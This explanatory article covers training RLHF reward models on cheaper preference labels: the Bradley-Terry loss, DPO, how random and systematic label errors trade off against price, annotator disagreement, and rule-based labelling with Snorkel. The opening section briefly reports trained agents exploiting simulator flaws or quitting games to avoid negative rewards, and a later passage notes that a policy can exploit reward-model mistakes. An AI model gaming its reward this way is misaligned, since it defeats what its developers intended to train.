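# Weak Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Training on Cheaper Preference Labels

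## Preference labels and what cheaper ones replace

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training on many thousands of these judgements shifts the model towards the kind of response that people marked as better. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Programmers who try often leave loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which trained agents exploited flaws in a simulator or left a game early to avoid negative rewards. It is also much easier to compare two responses than to write a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as one of the main intuitions for why preference data work so well.

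The drawback is that RLHF needs many judgements. In machine learning, weak supervision means training on labels that are cheaper than an expert's but worse in some respect. In RLHF, this means that most of the judgements come from rules in code, other language models or users' reactions, and experts supply a few.

### From one pair to a trained policy

The unit of data is the preference pair, a prompt with two responses. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a short example from a public dataset of the AI company Anthropic. The prompt is a question about the year Nebraska joined the union, and the two responses are "1867" and "What year?". The human labeller chose "1867".

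*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used preference pairs to train InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned a pretrained model on answers that people had written, to teach it to follow instructions. Models then generated several responses to each prompt in a new set, and labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs.

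The pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt with one response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Labellers never supply such numbers, only choices, so the training needs a link between the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

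P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = − average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives "1867" a score of 2 and "What year?" a score of 1. The predicted probability of the human choice, "1867", is then 0.73, and the loss on the pair is 0.31. If the label were reversed, the loss would be 1.31. The reversed label would also change the scores more, because the loss changes with the score difference at a rate equal to the probability the model gave to the answer that the label rejects. That rate is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the wrong one. A wrong label therefore has the most effect on pairs that the reward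 model already orders correctly, which is one reason errors in cheap labels matter more than one would expect from their number.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to both Nebraska scores does not change its result. The amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes from this that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. Evaluators therefore also test a reward model on pairs. Its accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response with the better label.

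In the last step the reward model stands in for the labeller. The language model in training, called the policy, writes a response to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, reference)

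Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the reference is the policy before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model scores accurately, since a policy that strays further can exploit the reward model's mistakes. It also keeps the policy from collapsing to a few high-scoring answers.

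Training the policy requires no human labels. The InstructGPT team used about 31,000 unlabelled prompts for this step. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this is already a form of learning from partly labelled data, because the labelled examples train the reward model and the unlabelled ones improve the policy. The standard pipeline therefore already extends human judgements to prompts that nobody labelled, and weak supervision methods go further by spending less on the preference pairs used to train the reward model.

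Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to the objective above: the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Rearranging this equation gives the reward as β · log(policy probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. This leaves a loss that can train the policy directly. For the Nebraska pair, training lowers the loss by making "1867" more likely relative to "What year?" than it is under the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training. DPO does not reduce the number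 of labels needed, and it gives up an advantage that Kaufmann and colleagues list for the older method, which is that the reward model can be examined by itself before any policy depends on it.

### Why the pipeline keeps asking for labels

A comparison between two responses gives at most one bit of information. The reward model must learn to rank poems, summaries, code and medical advice from these comparisons, so the datasets are large. Labellers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts for the InstructGPT reward model, and an Anthropic dataset contains about 169,000 pairs.

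The labels also go out of date. Once the policy has learned to stop answering "What year?", it can learn little more from the Nebraska pair. Developers now need to know whether a bare "1867" is better than a full sentence with the exact date, and the old labels don't cover that comparison. They therefore try to collect comparisons on responses from the current model or a close relative, known as on-policy data. Ouyang and colleagues describe a repeated cycle of collecting comparisons on the best policy so far, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection, according to Lambert. DPO in its original form has the same problem, because it learns from a fixed set of pairs. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) notes that online variants address this by generating new responses during training,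 which then need new labels.

This need may be less strict than common practice suggests. Lambert himself calls it poorly documented, and most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the earlier supervised models, with only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Experts cannot easily keep up with such a loop. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Lambert describes an even slower process for buying such data from a vendor. The two sides negotiate a contract and agree on instructions, including corner cases. Work in mathematics or programming has to be scheduled weeks ahead. The labels arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early ones, while both sides are still agreeing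 on what counts as a good response. By the time the best batches arrive, the model may have changed.

Even careful labellers often disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, reports "significant disagreement even between labelers who have a similar understanding of the task". A clean label is therefore one that a study treats as correct, usually because an expert gave it or several people agreed on it, though some clean labels are wrong.

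### Wrong, partial and missing labels

Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* divides weak supervision into inaccurate, inexact and incomplete supervision. Each type has a clear counterpart in preference data.

Hauptvogel and colleagues chose the Nebraska pair as an illustration because their automatic labeller got it wrong. The labeller combined simple rules about features such as length, vocabulary and tone, but no rule checked facts, and it picked "What year?". A weak label is a cheap label like this one, expected to be wrong some of the time. The noise rate is the share of labels that differ from the clean label. The effect of the errors also depends on whether they follow a pattern. If a tired labeller slips at random, the slips partly cancel over many pairs. Rules that reward length and ignore truth produce systematic error, which goes in the same direction every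 time, and a reward model trained on their labels learns the error along with the preference. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels from small ones. They make the same distinction and say that a weak model's errors depend on the example and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

A label can also be partial, providing less information than a comparison would. A user who clicks thumbs-up under "1867" has approved of one response without comparing it with any other. A rating for a whole conversation does not show which reply earned it. Both signals can be accurate, but the Bradley-Terry loss can use them only after they are converted into preferences, and the conversion adds assumptions.

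Most often, the label is missing. Prompts and responses cost little to generate, so a developer may have a few thousand labelled pairs and hundreds of thousands of unlabelled ones. Zhou names two ways to handle this. Active learning picks the unlabelled examples most worth an expert's time, and semi-supervised learning uses the unlabelled examples without further expert input.

Real sources tend to have more than one of these faults. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (2020) therefore treats them as three axes of a cube, so a source can have each fault to a different degree. For example, user reactions are partial, absent for most responses, and sometimes mistaken.

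### What "as good as full supervision" can mean

Studies of cheap labels usually compare them with a fully supervised baseline, which is the same model trained the same way with a human or other trusted label on every pair. A claim to match that baseline can be about the labels, the reward model or the policy.

Equal label accuracy means that the cheap labels agree with clean ones as often as the labels they replace. This is the easiest claim to check, since it takes only a few hundred clean labels, but it predicts the results of later stages poorly. A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on clean labels from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and used it to label pairs for a larger one. The small model reached 74.03% accuracy on held-out pairs, and the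 larger model trained on its labels reached 75.74%.

Two reward models are equally accurate if they order the same share of held-out pairs correctly, so the comparison depends on which pairs are used. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, the weakly trained student scored 3.6 points below the same large model trained on clean HelpSteer3 labels, which reached 79.34%. On a different dataset of helpfulness preferences, the student scored 54.42% and the model trained on clean labels scored 60.98%, a gap of 6.6 points. Testing only on HelpSteer3 would have understated the accuracy lost by using cheaper labels.

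The developer ultimately wants an equally good policy. The usual measure is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to the other's, and two equally good policies would each win about half the time. Policy quality need not track reward-model accuracy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* used cheap automatic checks to label training data for a reward model that works on images and text. Using that reward model reduced hallucination in captions by 5.1 points on the CHAIR measure, which counts objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks. Yet the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark of preference pairs fell below that of the model it replaced.

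### The share of the gap recovered

A result from weak labels means little without a lower point of comparison. More data normally helps a model, but *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* (2021) reviews many cases in which adding weak data left it worse than training on the small clean set alone. Any method therefore has two reference points, the small clean set and the fully supervised baseline, and a single figure places it between them:

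share of the gap recovered = (weak result − small-set result) / (fully supervised result − small-set result)

Suppose a team has 20,000 pairs and can afford clean labels for 1,000. A reward model trained on those 1,000 reaches 64% accuracy, and one trained on clean labels for all 20,000 would reach 74%. With 1,000 clean labels and 19,000 weak ones, the team gets 71%, which recovers 7 points of the 10-point gap, or 70%. Reporting 71/74, or 96% of full supervision, would sound far better but hide that the 1,000 clean labels alone already give 86%. If the weak labels had lowered accuracy to 62%, the share of the gap recovered would be −20%.

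The formula goes back to the "performance gap recovered" of Burns and colleagues, but they set the lower point at the accuracy of the weak model that supplied the labels. With labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, they typically recovered about half of the gap to a fully supervised GPT-4 on language benchmarks, and nearly 80% with a modified loss. Their results on reward modelling were particularly poor. Le and colleagues use the same definition, and the HelpSteer3 accuracies above give (75.74 − 74.03) / (79.34 − 74.03), or 32%. Such a figure does not measure what the weak labels added for a buyer. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the small model had learned from clean labels on half of the training data. Anyone who owned those labels could have trained the large model on them directly, so the fair lower point for a buyer is the accuracy of the large model trained on that clean set.

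The ratio also becomes meaningless when the gap between the weak teacher and the fully supervised model is small. In another of Le and colleagues' experiments, the weak teacher scored 71.05% and the fully supervised model 71.31%. This gap of 0.26 points was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of either model. One method scored 72.77%, which gives a ratio of 661%. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the accuracies used to compute it.

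### The cheaper sources

The sources in the table below differ mainly in what supplies the judgement an expert would otherwise give. Some replace the expert on every pair, while others still have the expert label some pairs. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses a light model that matches images to text to give the first labels, and passes a pair to the expert when the model's label is uncertain.

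| Source | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling functions: short rules in code that pick a response or abstain | Patterns that go with preference, and some clean labels to check them | Whatever the rules do not measure, and pairs on which all of them abstain |
| Automatic checks of correctness | Tasks with a known answer or a testable instruction | Quality beyond the check, and open-ended prompts |
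| AI feedback: labels from a language model | A capable model and written criteria | Human judgement of the individual pair, including where the model is consistently wrong |
| Pseudo-labels: labels from a model trained on a small labelled set | A clean set good enough to train the first model | Preferences that the small set does not cover |
| Ratings and user reactions | Raters, or a product with users | The direct comparison, and the users who do not react |
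| Expert labels on selected pairs | An expert on call and a usable measure of uncertainty | Confident mistakes on pairs that never reach the expert |

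## How much error a cheaper label can carry and still pay

A cheaper label is worth buying when its price is low enough to make up for its errors. To check this, a buyer needs to know the price of each kind of label and how many error-prone labels can replace one accurate label.

### What a label costs

Published prices for an ordinary human comparison start at about ten cents. *RLHF for Enterprise LLMs*, a vendor's guide for buyers, gives $0.10 to $0.50 for a general comparison. Digital Divide Data, another labelling vendor, gives a range from well under a dollar to several dollars. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use $1.30, which they derived from the wage bill of a 2022 red-teaming project as a rough estimate of what collecting such data again would cost.

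Expert prices are harder to find. *RLHF for Enterprise LLMs* quotes $1.50 to more than $8.00 per task for legal, medical or financial experts, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a seller. Labels are also only part of the cost. The same guide says that a serious programme needs at least 10,000 pairs and commonly costs $50,000 or more, yet 10,000 general comparisons at its top price would cost only $5,000. Quality checks, software, disputed labels and repeat rounds account for much of the rest. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

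Labels from language models cost far less. Banerjee and colleagues had an open-weight model vote 32 times on each pair and took the majority. At July 2026 rates, this cost about $0.010 per pair for helpfulness and $0.019 for summaries, with under 2% of the total going to generating the prompts and responses. A single vote therefore cost well under a tenth of a cent. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared people and models on a simpler task, identifying hate speech in TikTok comments. Crowd workers cost $0.083 per comment, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Because the comments were short and labelled one at a time, neither price applies directly to comparisons of two long responses.

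On these figures, a comparison from an ordinary human costs 5 to 130 times as much as one from a model, and a comparison from an expert costs roughly 80 to 800 times as much as one from a model.

### The exchange rate for random errors

Suppose careful labellers choose response A over response B with probability p. A cheap source makes the same choices, except that it flips each label at random with probability e. The share of its labels that favour A is then

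q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as the flip rate e is below one half, the majority stays on the same side, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Halving the lead quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it, because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. On a pair that divides labellers almost evenly, a label from the cheaper source therefore carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as one from a source with no flips. This fraction is 0.64 at a 10% flip rate, 0.16 at 30% and 0.04 at 40%, so four labels at 30% provide as much information as one at 10%.

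Clearer pairs lose more. The standard measure of how precisely a label pins down the score difference is its Fisher information, and for any p the share that survives the flips is

information kept = (1 − 2e)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

The second factor equals 1 when p is one half and is smaller otherwise. If careful labellers choose A 90% of the time, randomly flipping 10% of the labels leaves 39% of the information. The rare choices of B on such a pair show how large the gap is, and random flips mix them with false ones.

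On close pairs, a cheap label is worth buying if it costs less than (1 − 2e)² times the price of an unflipped label. The break-even prices in the last column below are based on a price of $1.30 for an unflipped label.

| Labels flipped at random | Information kept, close pair | Information kept, 90:10 pair | Labels that equal one unflipped label, close pair | Break-even price, close pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
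| 10% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 1.6 | $0.83 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.8 | $0.47 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 6.3 | $0.21 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.015 | 25 | $0.05 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 0.004 | 100 | $0.01 |

Each extra pair also requires generating two responses and some training time, so a fair comparison adds those costs to the price of both the cheaper and the more expensive label. These costs matter little for short chat responses and more for long ones.

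Human labels also contain errors, so it takes fewer cheap labels to replace one than if it were perfect. If two labellers make independent random errors at the same rate e, and each pair has a clear right answer, they agree on a share a of pairs, where 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)². The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If random errors caused every disagreement, each labeller would be wrong on about 16% of pairs, and one of their labels would contain 0.45 times as much information as a perfect one. Replacing one of their labels would then take 2.8 labels with a 30% error rate, compared with 6.3 for a perfect label.

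By this calculation, a model label that costs one cent gives as much value per dollar as a $1.30 human label even at a flip rate of about 46%, which is barely better than a coin toss. This holds only if the errors are random.

### Why the rate fails for systematic error

Suppose careful labellers split 50:50 between two equally good responses, one short and one long, so the correct score difference is zero. A second source gives the same labels, except that 5 in every 100 switch from the short response to the long one. If errors at that rate were random flips, the labels would keep 0.81 of their information. Here the errors change the split to 55:45, and a reward model trained on these labels learns a score difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, in favour of length. More labels from this source make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to zero.

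The unbiased labellers' estimate also has sampling error. For a close pair the typical error is 2/√n with n labels, which is 0.2 at n = 100. A hundred unbiased labels on this contrast are therefore about as accurate as an unlimited number of biased ones, and a larger unbiased sample is more accurate. If the errors were instead random flips at a rate of 30%, 625 labels would match the hundred. No fixed number of biased labels is worth one clean label, because the value of biased labels depends on how many clean ones the developer could afford instead.

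The distinction between noise and bias matters especially for model-made labels, the cheapest source. According to Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a publisher's summary of a textbook chapter, human preference data tend to be high in noise and low in bias, while model-made preference data tend to be low in noise and high in bias. Banerjee and colleagues found low noise when they bought 32 votes on each pair: on helpfulness, an average of 91.9% of the votes agreed with the pair's majority. Repeated voting removes a judge's random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for some kind of response, because that preference affects every vote.

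In their main experiment, they trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human or synthetic data, spending the same amount on each. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data, which is unsurprising because $1,000 buys only 769 human pairs. Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794 when the synthetic budget reached $1,000. Models trained on the human labels of HelpSteer3 kept improving slowly, and at $13,000 two of the three passed the best synthetic result. On summaries, human data did not catch up at any budget tested.

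Banerjee and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the quality of the synthetic data. A biased judge is only one possible cause, since a single 8-billion-parameter model also wrote all the responses. Mixing the sources did not raise the ceiling either. On summaries, Llama models trained on a mixture won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. This suggests that synthetic and human labels differ in more than random noise, since otherwise their information would roughly add up.

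### Controlled tests with damaged labels

The exchange rate describes information about scores, but a developer cares about the policy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early controlled test of how label noise affects the policy. Earlier studies had mostly put the noise in preference data between 20% and 40%, and the researchers wanted to know how much noise at those rates harms performance.

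Nobody knows the true label of a real pair, so the researchers treated a reward model's scores as correct. They trained one reward model with 11 billion parameters (T5-XXL) on human preferences for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. A smaller language model (T5-Large, 770 million parameters) wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired them at random. They labelled the pairs with a controlled share of errors, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and measured its win rate against the same model before DPO, with the large reward model as the judge.

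They simulated three kinds of error and tuned each to produce noise rates from 5% to 50%:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise chooses the better response with probability σ(score difference / γ). Mistakes gather on close pairs, and a larger γ produces more of them.
- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each response's score before comparing the two, as an inaccurate reward model might. It also affects mainly close pairs.

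Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At equal rates, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm. With 45% noise, the trained model still beat its starting point more than half the time. With 50%, where the labels carry no information, it lost more often than it won. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from the exchange rate when the dataset is large. At 30% noise, 0.16 of the information remains, which may still be enough to train on, but between 40% and 50% the last 0.04 disappears.

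The researchers then tried to limit the damage, in part through stronger regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Raising β, the DPO penalty for moving away from the reference model, generally did not help and sometimes made results worse. Raising the dropout rate, which switches off more of the network at random during training, made results significantly worse.

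Discarding pairs with low confidence, measured as σ of the difference between the two scores, worked better. A confidence threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the data, yet win rates rose consistently under stochastic and Gaussian noise, because close pairs held most of the errors. Filtering did not help against random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs. A threshold of 0.99 removed so much data that performance fell under every kind of noise. A developer would probably see smaller gains, since the confidence came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels.

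The test is a limited guide to buying labels. Digital Divide Data tells customers that a separate reward model can absorb some label noise and that DPO cannot, but Gao and colleagues trained only with DPO, so their results cannot show whether this is true. More importantly, none of their three kinds of noise included a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer or more confident-sounding responses. The simulated labellers made mistakes only at random or on close pairs. The finding that the noise rate matters more than the noise type therefore applies only to errors without such a bias.

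Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, damaged labels in a more recent setting and measured the reward model instead of the policy. Their dataset, HelpSteer2, records how much better one response is than the other on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They replaced a share of the labels with random levels, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a loss in which the boundaries between levels are learned during training. With the original labels, the reward model scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs. The score fell to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half, 0.722 with three quarters, and 0.532, close to guessing, with all of them.

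Randomizing half of the labels corrupts the data much less than flipping half. A random draw from seven levels has the wrong sign three times in seven, so randomizing half reverses about 21% of the labels that express a preference and turns another 7% into ties. It lowered accuracy on safety pairs only from 0.897 to 0.878, but lowered accuracy on reasoning pairs from 0.804 to 0.619. A developer who needs a reward model for reasoning would therefore want cleaner labels than the overall score suggests.

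Afsharrad and colleagues also tested "systematic shift noise", which moves labels by one level. Scores stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when every label moved. Despite the name, this was not a patterned bias either, because the direction of each move was random. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse a preference. The run in which every label moved scored highest, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths in these results could be due to chance.

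### How noisy the public datasets are

A buyer needs an error rate to use the exchange rate, and published estimates vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise of 3.58% in HelpSteer, a predecessor of the HelpSteer datasets above, and 6.09% in UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled. It estimates 38.97% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, and 47.77% in SHP, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments.

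The estimates are counts of labels flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags a label when a trained classifier's predictions contradict it. A flagged label may still be right. This is a particular problem for HH-RLHF, whose labellers only said which of two responses was better. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for it, about twice the roughly 161,000 pairs in its training set, so the program seems to have checked each response separately. As Lambert points out, a comparison can be a good label even when both responses are wrong. A classifier given only the chosen response may flag that label anyway. HelpSteer consists of ratings of single responses, which suit this kind of check, and this may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

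A single noise rate cannot capture the problem with SHP's labels, which record real human choices, but largely about something other than helpfulness. If 47.77% of the labels were random flips, each label would carry about 0.002 of the information of a correct one, and training on them should change very little. Banerjee and colleagues found instead that models trained on SHP fell below the untrained baseline in all three model families. Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness, and forum comments do not read like an assistant's replies. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not close the gap with HelpSteer3.

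### When disagreement is not an error

A noise rate makes sense only if each pair has a correct label. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that what counts as correct depends on the annotators' role (extension, evidence or authority), which developers rarely state.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. A label is wrong if the designers would have chosen differently, and the designers can overrule it freely. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and one of their criteria for selecting labellers was at least 75% agreement with their own labels. Disagreement between labellers is noise in this role, and the exchange rate applies as long as the errors are random.

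When labels serve as evidence, annotators help establish something the designers don't already know. Expertise matters and disagreement again points to error if that is a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, but disagreement is part of the answer if it is what a community finds offensive. Coyne argues that in the second case developers should keep the share of annotators on each side instead of reducing it to a majority vote, and should not screen annotators by how well they agree. He reads Anthropic's early work as a case of evidence, because its researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. The workers' agreement rate was only 63%, and how much of the disagreement counts as error depends on what the labels were meant to measure.

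When annotators act as an authority, they have a say in how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects, much as a legislature does. An annotator who disagrees with the majority is therefore not making a mistake, and checking labels against the designers' own would defeat the purpose of giving annotators a say. This role requires a random or representative sample of the population, which an ordinary pool of contractors does not provide.

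Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. InstructGPT's labellers were told to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but not whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suggests that such instructions lead annotators to answer different questions, which may partly explain the low agreement rates in the literature. Clearer instructions could fix this and cost less than extra labels. He also recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, so that, for example, experts could check factual accuracy and a representative sample of people could judge offensiveness.

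Under the Bradley-Terry model, some disagreement between labellers is normal, so the noise rates in these tests can include disagreement that the model already predicts. When γ is 1, the stochastic noise of Gao and colleagues gives exactly the choice probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the scores they treated as true. Their settings imply that labellers who behaved exactly as the formula assumes would have been assigned a noise rate between 20% and 25% for summaries and just under 30% for dialogue.

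The choice of target can reverse which source looks better. Suppose 60% of users prefer a brief response to a question and 40% prefer a detailed one. Measured against the majority choice, labels from individual users have a noise rate of 40%, while a model judge that always picks the brief response has a noise rate of zero. Training on the users' labels gives a reward model a score difference of about 0.4, which reproduces the 60:40 split. Training on the judge's unanimous labels keeps pushing the difference higher, as if nobody wanted detail. The judge is cheaper and more accurate if the designers only want their own preference for brevity carried out, but if they want to represent their users, its labels contain a systematic error that the noise rate does not measure.

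## Writing simple rules that label pairs

A labelling function might pick the longer of two responses, or the one with fewer offensive words, and abstain when the two tie. Running the rule on another hundred thousand pairs costs almost nothing. The main expense is finding rules that correlate with preference at all and collecting the clean labels needed to check them.

### From a labelled sample to weak labels

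Writing the rules starts with a small labelled set. Hauptvogel and colleagues tried the method on four public datasets. In each large dataset, they kept the original labels on 1% to 10% of the pairs, removed them from most of the rest, and set a tenth aside for testing. They then searched the labelled part for features that separate chosen responses from rejected ones. Chosen responses were longer on average in all four datasets. They were also harder to read, by a formula that counts words, sentences and syllables, and used a less varied vocabulary.

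Some patterns in labeled pairs may be too unreliable to use as rules. In HH-RLHF, where people chose the better response, harmful words were more common in rejected responses. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, they were slightly more common in chosen responses (235 versus 200). The researchers decided against a rule that rewards harmful words because they doubted the pattern would hold on new data.

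The next step is to turn the features into rules. Most rules compare the two responses on one number, such as word count, and abstain when the numbers are equal or fall outside the range where the feature seemed to matter. For one rule, GPT-4 generated regular expressions, which are patterns that match text such as expressions of uncertainty or lists of pros and cons. The researchers kept a pattern if it was common enough and appeared at least 10% more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse.

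Coverage and accuracy on the labelled set show how useful a rule is. Coverage is the share of pairs for which the rule makes a choice, and accuracy is the share of those choices that match the original label. The UltraFeedback columns below use a version that the data company Argilla recalculated from GPT-4's separate ratings after finding the overall scores inconsistent.

| The rule picks the response with | HH-RLHF coverage | HH-RLHF accuracy | Recalculated UltraFeedback coverage | Recalculated UltraFeedback accuracy |
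|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text | 88.54% | 52.36% | 95.06% | 67.43% |
| Harder text | 74.50% | 52.74% | 68.98% | 57.80% |
| Less varied vocabulary | 50.81% | 53.65% | 52.88% | 63.90% |
| More positive tone | 83.68% | 52.39% | 64.60% | 55.85% |
| More numbers | 6.99% | 53.31% | 50.61% | 71.70% |
| More good and fewer bad patterns | 27.93% | 54.40% | 29.11% | 60.77% |
| Fewer offensive words | 1.31% | 60.00% | not used | not used |
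| Fewer harmful words | 4.42% | 57.75% | not used | not used |
| Fewer "bad" (mostly obscene) words | 1.89% | 57.30% | not used | not used |

Judged against the human labels, the rules that label many pairs are barely more accurate than chance, and the most accurate rule labels almost none of them. Its 60% accuracy is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way because it was measured on roughly 190 pairs.

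A label model then combines the votes. Suppose each rule makes its mistakes independently of the others, and neither response is favoured in advance. A vote from a rule with accuracy a then shifts the log-odds towards its pick by

weight = log(a / (1 − a))

and an abstention shifts nothing. On HH-RLHF the weight is 0.094 for length, 0.176 for regular expressions and 0.405 for offensive keywords. If all three pick the same response, the weights add up to 0.676, which corresponds to a probability of about 66%. If length and regular expressions both oppose the keyword rule, the keyword rule still wins, with a probability of 53%.

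In the last two steps, the developer keeps the pairs on which the label model is most confident and trains the reward model on these together with the original labels. Simple arithmetic shows why it helps to discard the rest. Suppose n original labels are pooled with m weak ones that differ from the originals at random with probability e. On close pairs, the ratio of signal to sampling noise then goes from √n to

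(n + m(1 − 2e)) / √(n + m)

The combined rules matched 52.97% of the removed HH-RLHF labels. Adding all 130,248 of these weak labels to 14,472 original ones would roughly halve the ratio, even if every error were random.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The weights above use accuracies measured on labelled pairs. Snorkel (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019), a widely used open-source system for weak supervision, can estimate these accuracies without any labels. It treats each true label as a hidden variable and looks for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable, summing over both possible values of each hidden label.

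Three rules are enough to show why this works. Call 2a − 1 the edge of a rule, so that a coin toss has an edge of zero and a perfect rule an edge of one. If two rules make independent errors at rates that do not depend on which response is better, then on pairs where both vote

2 × (share of agreement) − 1 = edge of the first × edge of the second

Suppose rules A and B agree on 62% of pairs, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 54%. The products of their edges are then 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives A's edge squared, 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36. A therefore has an edge of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80%. The same steps give accuracies of 70% for B and 60% for C, all without using any clean labels.

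Three rules with accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% would agree with each other exactly as often as rules with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, so the method must also assume that most rules beat chance. Conditional independence is the more important assumption. It means that once the true label is known, one rule's vote gives no further information about another's.

Preference rules tend to violate this independence assumption. A longer text repeats more words, which lowers the usual measure of varied vocabulary, so the length rule and the vocabulary rule often pick the same response. If they were independent, the two rules would agree on 50.2% of pairs, given their accuracies on HH-RLHF. That is only 0.2 points above an even split, and even a slight correlation between the rules would have a much larger effect. Chance alone moves an agreement rate by about 0.4 points on 14,472 pairs. A developer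 who has labels can avoid the problem by measuring each accuracy directly, although telling 52.36% from chance takes about 1,800 votes.

### When the same evidence counts twice

Suppose one obscenity appears on both the offensive list and the "bad" list. The second match provides no new information, but a label model that assumes the rules are independent still adds the second list's weight of 0.294, which raises the probability in the three-rule example from 66% to 73%. Ratner and colleagues call this double counting.

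Correlation between rules also distorts their estimated accuracies. In one extreme example, five rules are copies of one another and are right half the time, while five others are independent and right 99% of the time. The copies always agree, which is most likely under the independence assumption if they are always right. The model therefore estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of the good rules at 50%.

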